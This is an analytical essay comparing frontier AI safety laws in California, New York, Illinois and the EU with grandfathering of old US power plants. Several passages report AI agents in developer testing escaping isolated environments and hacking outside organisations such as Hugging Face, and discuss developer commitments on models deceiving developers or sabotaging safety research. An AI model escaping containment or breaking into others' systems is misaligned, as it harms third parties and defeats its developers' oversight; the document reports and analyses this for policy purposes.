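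*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that a developer's promises become binding once they are in its framework. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement or doesn't report a critical incident. Nobody else can sue for these fines, so a rival or campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

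A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. But the law doesn't define what counts as one violation, and a court that counted every day or every user separately could impose a much larger total fine.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to approve the change or accept the justification. Alder could reduce its promised testing from 8 weeks to 2, explain that Cedar tests for only 2, and still comply with SB 53. Developers can therefore still use the competitor clauses in their voluntary policies. A developer that expects to miss a commitment also has a reason to rewrite it beforehand, since breaking it could bring a fine and rewriting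 it only requires an explanation. The law is still an improvement on a voluntary policy, which a company could change or ignore without telling anyone.

### Why a vague framework is harder to break

Suppose Alder's framework promises 8 weeks of testing before each release, while Cedar's promises "appropriate testing". Alder releases its next model after 7 weeks of testing and Cedar after 2. Alder has clearly broken its framework, and Cedar probably hasn't, although Alder tested for more than three times as long. Alder's lawyers will advise it to remove the 8-week figure. SB 53 therefore penalizes strict developers, as does any standard based on a company's own record.

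Vague wording also makes it harder for employees to report a breach. Kodama and Chen explain that California protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken its published safety policy. An engineer at Alder could point to the sentence about 8 weeks, but one at Cedar would have to argue about what "appropriate" means, or use a separate protection for risk staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

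Frameworks can be only so vague, because one that fails to describe its approach to the ten matters doesn't comply with the law. How much detail California should demand is still open, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists it among the choices the state must make early.

The published policies already differ in how easily anyone could prove a breach. The table compares three developers' commitments on the risk that a model deceives or works against its developer.

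| Developer | What triggers the commitment | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 of its policy | A model has enough access and independence to sabotage important work | Publish its capabilities, the monitoring in place and the level of risk |
| OpenAI, at the release of GPT-5.3-Codex | High cybersecurity capability; on OpenAI's reading, only together with the ability to work alone for long periods | Put in place safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities |
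| xAI, August 2025 | A model lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Not deploy the model |

All three commitments could satisfy SB 53. Anthropic can keep its commitment by publishing an honest report, even if the risk it reports is high. OpenAI promises safeguards, but the condition that triggers them is open to dispute. xAI's commitment is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it includes a number and a named test. It is also the one its developer most clearly appeared to miss, though xAI released its coding model before SB 53 took effect. A company looking at the episode today could reasonably decide to leave numbers out of its framework.

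### The case for letting developers write the standard

The main argument for SB 53 is that nobody yet knows what the right standard is. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in poor rules, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. An earlier Carnegie Endowment piece (2025) describes the requirements as ones that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

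In the invented example, legislators who don't know whether 2 weeks of testing or 8 is enough might require 5 and be wrong. If Alder and Cedar instead publish their methods and results, the state may learn whether Alder found serious problems in its last 3 weeks of testing or found nothing. It could then base a minimum on that evidence. Brookings similarly values the regular updates and reports because they create continuing oversight, which a one-time approval would not.

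This argument depends on the quality of the evidence, some of which goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send the office a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only anonymised totals of the incidents, starting in 2027. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though they must explain why and keep the originals for five years. There are good reasons to keep security weaknesses secret, but researchers outside the government can't compare results they never see. Even the state will have difficulty comparing developers that use different tests and thresholds.

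Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles. It calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. The legislature's opening findings mention due care, but the duties that carry fines are to publish, report, be truthful and follow the framework. Brookings therefore goes further than the law's text supports when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate.

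*Trust but Verify* also accepts that SB 53 is only a first step and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and to learn of serious incidents. Its contributors know the subject well, and some now have a stake in it. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

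The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over when the framework required safeguards against a model going rogue. OpenAI conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report it released with the model.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. If a developer can explain what its framework means on the day it launches a product, it may interpret the framework to suit that product. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing California's laws.

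SB 53 would excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. To find such a failure, though, a court would first have to decide what an ambiguous sentence in the framework required, and any doubt would favor the developer that wrote it.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

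In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident shows why. An event must be one of the following:

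- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

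A break-in at another company can be serious without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. The last definition comes closest to covering such a break-in, but it applies only if the developer is deceived and catastrophic risk materially increases. Legislators set the threshold high enough to exclude the early warnings most useful to a law based on gathering evidence.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, and it wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Scott Wiener, the state senator who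 wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's duties would have begun before training, although this doesn't establish that they would have prevented the attack.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation. At the end of September, his office announced a demand for information and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

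Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped and misled the public about its controls. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 binds a developer only to its published framework, and a company may have many other internal policies, so breaking one does not necessarily breach the law.

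The lawsuit's two claims rest on laws older than SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. A breach of SB 53 could still support the competition claim, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under that law if it violates another statute.

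The older laws offer the state remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The fines under these laws are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state would have to prove 200 violations by both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to collect the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models could benefit the public more than fines under either the older laws or SB 53.

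OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own count, according to which the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. His office learned of the figure only after a well-known attack had led to an investigation. If SB 53 worked as its supporters intend, the state would routinely learn of such incidents.

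### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days, and their frameworks must be more detailed. Requiring more detail somewhat narrows the gap between Alder and Cedar, since Cedar would find it harder to promise only "appropriate testing". But New York, like California, leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

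New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. The Future of Privacy Forum reported before the signing that the bill would ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under that ban, a court could have found a model too dangerous even if its developer had fully followed its own framework. At the signing in December 2025, the governor's office announced lower fines, of up to $1 million and $3 million, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

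WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register with the state from November. Under SB 53 a company largely decides for itself whether it is covered, and a register gives officials a list to check. The register would be most useful against evasion if it also recorded who owns each developer and whose models and staff it has taken over. Officials could then see that Alder's new subsidiary was the old Alder under another name, but they would still need a rule that applied the old company's commitments to the new one.

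Congress could override all of these laws. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that pre-empts it, and the Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. A developer that dislikes state rules can therefore lobby for weaker national rules instead of restructuring itself.

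### Illinois and the question of what an auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. California and New York considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. California legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, CSIS reports, while in New York it met fierce opposition.

| Law | Who writes the framework | Outside assessment |
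|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Optional; the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, in more detail | Optional, with disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Compulsory annual audits from 2028 |

An audit can check whether a developer followed its framework or whether the framework is good enough. Audits under a law of this kind are mainly suited to checking compliance, because the developer's own text is the most specific standard auditors have. An auditor who visited Alder could report that it tested for 7 weeks after promising 8. At Cedar, the auditor could confirm that some testing took place, but would have no agreed standard for judging whether 2 weeks was too short.

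Compliance audits would still help. Outsiders have to judge from public documents whether a developer kept its promises, as The Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but an auditor could check internal records. An honest auditor might also report that Cedar's wording is too vague to audit. That would embarrass Cedar more than Alder and reduce the advantage of writing a vague framework.

Testing the model itself comes closer to judging whether the safeguards are adequate. If outside experts got past Cedar's safeguards in an afternoon, they would have shown that the safeguards were weak, whatever Cedar had promised in its framework. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards, so a developer that promised such tests would have to carry them out. It wouldn't have to fix any weaknesses revealed by the tests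 unless it had also promised to.

California returned to independent assessment in 2026 with two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors, with rules to keep them independent of the companies they examine. Independence matters because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to designate private organisations that would set safety standards and certify AI models against them, similar to the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed. A register can make an auditor more trustworthy, but the auditor can tell Cedar that 2 weeks is not enough only if it has an outside standard to apply, of the kind SB 813 originally planned.

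## The European Union: one set of duties for all, with more time for older models

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what the providers have promised in their own frameworks. An auditor who thought Cedar's 2 weeks of testing too short would therefore have stronger grounds to object in Europe. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The duties depend on where the model is sold, so a developer that moved its laboratory from Dublin to Texas would still have to meet them if it kept selling in Europe.

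Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model should not be classed as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, so a small but strong model like o1-mini would not automatically escape the heavier duties.

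Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities, along with any corrective measures
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and tampering

A developer that makes few promises and keeps those promises can comply with SB 53 but still breach Article 55, which requires developers to reduce the risk. However, Article 55 sets no figure for how much testing or security is enough.

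### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drawn up by thirteen independent experts, fills in some of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that providers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign and adhere to it get a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

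The European Commission's list names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names three large Chinese companies that also had not signed.

| Chapters signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
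| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any duty under the Act. Meta must still satisfy the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements by other adequate means, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. A company in this position has to make its own case for each duty without knowing whether the Commission will accept it. The obvious way to do so is to compare its measures with those in the Code and defend every difference, so the Code influences even companies that rejected it.

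### How uniform the standard is

Signatories of the safety chapter must write a framework, much as large developers must in California. The Code gives them a common list of risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company defines its own levels of dangerous capability and its own test of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

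| Part of the standard | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The main risks to assess | The Code, for all signatories |
| The capability level that triggers stronger safeguards | Each provider |
| How much remaining risk is acceptable | Each provider, which must justify its choice |
| Whether the result satisfies the Act | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |

Alder and Cedar could therefore both sign and assess the same list of risks, while Alder tests for 8 weeks and Cedar for 2. The EU standard sets the same duties for the whole industry, but each developer sets its own thresholds.

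It still differs from California's law in who makes the final judgement. The Commission's AI Office can ask Cedar why 2 weeks is enough, compare the answer with Alder's, and test the model itself if it isn't satisfied. Alder therefore has less reason than in California to delete the 8-week figure from its framework, since the AI Office could still ask questions about a vaguer text. This depends on the AI Office having the staff and the confidence to call a leading developer's judgement inadequate. Until it does so, each company's own thresholds are the standard in practice.

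### Two more years for older models

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) gives providers of models already on the market by that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began between those two dates.

| When the model reached the EU market | When the provider must comply | When the Commission can enforce |
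|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
| On or after 2 August 2025 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* rewords the paragraph on older high-risk systems but leaves the one on older general-purpose models unchanged.

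The two paragraphs create different incentives to improve older systems. An older high-risk system stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline, which is 2030. Because improving a high-risk system may end its exemption, the owner has a reason to leave it alone, as the owners of some old US power plants did with their plants. Older general-purpose models have a fixed deadline, and improving one doesn't bring the deadline forward. The provider therefore has no reason to hold back improvements, but has a reason to release them as updates to the old model rather than as a new one.

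The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when an update becomes a new model. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that an early, stricter draft treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP under the thresholds then proposed. The final version dropped this test. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run is part of the same model's life and never creates a new one.

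Suppose that Alder released a model in Europe in June 2025, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then kept improving it.

| Alder's release | Compute added | Status under the final guidelines | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: fine-tuning for coding | 1 × 10²⁴ | Same model | 2 August 2027 |
| May 2026: long reinforcement learning run | 2 × 10²⁵ | Same model | 2 August 2027 |
| January 2027: trained again from the beginning, sold under the old name | 9 × 10²⁵ | New model | On release |

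Under the draft, the November update would have counted as a new model because it used more than 300 times the proposed limit. Under the final text, Alder can add half as much compute again by May 2026 and keep its extra time. A new large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, would end that extra time. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) treats the pre-training run as the central concept and warns that the Commission may change its approach as technology and markets develop. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could disagree.

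Under the simpler rule, regulators don't have to argue over every update, which is the difficulty Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in rules that start with each new model. But reinforcement learning after the main run can make a model much more capable, so its risks may grow while the deadline stays the same. Version numbers don't show whether two products share a pre-training run, so the AI Office has to ask the provider. Still, the exemption can't last beyond August 2027, however many updates a provider makes, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier will probably need a new pre-training run before then.

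### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model it did not train becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, that happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects this only in exceptional circumstances, so most companies that fine-tune a model will not take on a provider's duties.

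If Birch adapts Alder's June 2025 model, the threshold is a third of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵, so a modification using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP makes Birch a provider. Its duties are limited to what it changed, but it doesn't get Alder's extra time. Clifford Chance concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model from 2 August 2025 onwards, though it expects questions about how this works in practice. Alder could make the same change in May 2026 and have until August 2027 to comply, while Birch would have to comply at once. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the later date also covers modified versions, but only if both the original and the modified version were on the market before August 2025.

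Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if Birch doesn't know how much compute Alder used, the guidelines use the legal thresholds instead. The cutoff is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a modifier can raise the risk by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier could override that training. Removing safeguards takes far less compute than building a model, so it would usually fall below the one-third threshold. The guidelines can still cover such modifications,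 because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung see problems with placing the burden on either modifiers or original developers. Modifiers are numerous and scattered across the world, and they may lack the access to the model needed to find and reduce its risks. The original developer can't foresee every modification, and may become too restrictive if the law holds it responsible for all of them. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will have to make original developers guard against dangerous modifications, for example by limiting which changes others can make. Regulators would then place duties directly on modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's high threshold for modifiers fits this approach, provided that the Commission asks original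 providers what they have done about modification.

### Counting compute across linked projects

The 10²⁵ presumption and the one-third test both depend on the company's own calculation of training compute. If companies could choose what to include, two developers with the same model might report very different figures. The Act's recitals therefore call for a cumulative count of all compute used to improve a model's capabilities before release, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

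Developers often make a smaller model from a larger one by distillation, which means training the small model on the larger one's outputs, or by quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. In either case, the larger model's training compute also counts towards the smaller one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. This makes sense because much of what the small model can do comes from the large one. Suppose Alder trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distils it into a small one using another 3 × 10²⁴. The small model's total is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption applies, even though the compute for distillation alone would fall below the threshold.

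The guidelines do not settle whether several modifications by the same company add up towards one third. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act and the guidelines stress responsibility over a model's whole life, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. The Commission could remove the doubt by requiring one.

A regulator also needs to check the total, which it can do by comparing two independent estimates. The first uses the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second uses hardware records. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 percent of that speed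 for 3 million seconds (about five weeks), they perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

If a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ and its data centre's records point to 1.2 × 10²⁵, the AI Office can ask the provider to explain the difference. A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because the design formula is less reliable for unusual models and some of the chips may have been doing other work. The comparison also doesn't reveal undeclared training runs. To find those, regulators depend on monitoring large data centres and on employees who come forward. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the EU now has a whistleblower tool for reporting suspected breaches in confidence.

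An open letter from three civil society groups argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter, which Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### How weak duties on downstream companies can backfire

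A developer can also shift its duties to another company. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer outside Europe lets others use its model but explicitly excludes use in the EU, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. That company then takes on the duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about it.

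*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to examine what happens when the law puts duties on only the general developer, which builds the technology, or only the specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for either or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the general developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

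In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Write *s* for the general developer's share of revenue, *a* for the safety it builds in and *b* for the final level. The profits are:

- general developer: *s* × *b* − *a*²
- specialist: (1 − *s*) × *b* − (*b* − *a*)²

With no rule and an equal split, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, just below what the two companies already achieved together. The general developer can cut its investment to zero, because the specialist must make up the difference or give up the business.

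| Minimum required | Safety built in by the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum of 0.40, the general developer still earns more by investing nothing (0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, against 0.1875), and safety falls by a fifth. Below 0.375, investing nothing earns the developer less, so the rule has no effect. The result also holds when the companies bargain over the revenue. In the worked proof by Laufer and colleagues, the general developer ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety still falls to 0.49. They prove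 that in this version of the game, some weak minimum reduces safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety.

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. When each company knows that the law binds the other, both can invest more and earn more. Neither would invest more on a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it agreed to do.

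These results come from a theoretical model in which safety is a single number, every company obeys the minimum, and one general developer faces no rivals. Customers also pay for safety, at least in the simple version. The effect occurs only if the general developer was already investing in safety, because the rule on specialists displaces that investment. Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in simulations that added performance as a second quality, but they did not test the model against data from any real industry.

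The AI Act mostly avoids the combination that backfires, in which specialists have duties but the general-purpose provider does not. Its duties for general-purpose providers are already in force, while the Omnibus has postponed those for high-risk systems, many of which specialists build. The closest case arises when a developer excludes European use of its model, because a company that brings the model into the EU then carries the duties alone.

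### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models and demand corrective steps. It can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

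The office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. A provider that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, and the office can go on to evaluate the model if the provider's answers are inadequate.

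The hardest case so far concerns models that were not on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin had not verified the report.

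Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads it differently. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The lawyers' reading fits the Act's wording better, since a developer has hardly placed an escaped agent on the market. But the Act lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address, so the Commission's reading is closer to its purpose.

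If the lawyers are right, a developer that keeps its most capable model for internal research may owe no duties under the Act for that model. The Commission could still ask what the developer learned from the incidents about the models it sells in Europe. California, by contrast, requires large developers to assess and report the risks of internal use.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November it had announced no fine, recall or finding of a breach.

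## US power plants and workplaces: standards applied site by site

The EU's extra time for older AI models ends in August 2027, but the US Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing power plants from strict new limits with no end date. New plants had to meet emission standards written by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while the states decided what to require of existing ones. An existing plant came under the federal standards only if its owner modified it. The Act defines a modification as a physical change to the plant, or a change in how it operates, that increases its emissions of a pollutant or causes it to emit a new one.

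Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, gives three reasons for the exemption. Adding pollution controls to an old plant costs more than building them into a new one, changing the rules for existing plants seemed unfair, and the owners of existing plants had more political influence than potential builders of new ones. Lawmakers also expected the old plants to close soon. According to Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, people in the 1970s thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. More than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

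### New Source Review and routine maintenance

Congress tried to speed things up in 1977 with New Source Review, which requires a permit to build a major source of pollution or make a major modification to an existing one. One branch covers areas where the air already meets national standards, and a stricter branch covers areas where it does not. Existing plants kept their advantage, and Gremillion (2007), in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*, describes the branch for cleaner areas as continuing a tradition of favouring older facilities.

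The 1977 law made the advantage larger. It required new coal boilers at power plants to remove up to 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. Bialek and colleagues cite EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. A permit for a new coal boiler took more than 16 months on average between 2002 and 2014. The owner of an old boiler could avoid all of this by keeping it running and never making a change that counted as a major modification.

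The EPA exempted routine maintenance because no plant can run for decades without repairs. But an owner who replaces one worn part after another can end up with a largely rebuilt plant that the law still treats as old. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, trace the dispute over which work counts as routine maintenance. In 1988 the EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's substantial overhaul of several coal units was not routine, and a court largely agreed in 1990. For most of the next decade, the agency brought few cases against power companies.

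That changed on 3 November 1999, when the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits against utilities in the Midwest and South. The EPA also issued an order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity*. Some of the work at issue was 15 to 20 years old. The government wanted the companies to install modern controls or close the plants, and to pay up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that replacing old steam tubes was ordinary upkeep, and that the EPA had changed the rules after the fact.

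Strict enforcement could also block improvements. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed fitting two turbines with better blades, which would have saved fuel and made the turbines more reliable. An EPA official ruled that the change was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output to its earlier level.

In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that treated any replacement work as routine, and therefore exempt, if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in a year. An owner could spend the price of a whole plant over five years without losing the exemption. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

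### Whether a source is one boiler or the whole plant

New Source Review applies to a "source" of pollution, but the Act did not make clear whether a source is a whole plant or a single component. The definition determines which changes need a permit. In 1980 the EPA required a permit in the more polluted areas if either the whole plant or any single component would emit significantly more. A year later, under the Reagan administration, it let states count only the whole plant's emissions. An owner could then add or replace equipment without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. People called this the bubble because it treated the plant as if it sat under a dome with one opening.

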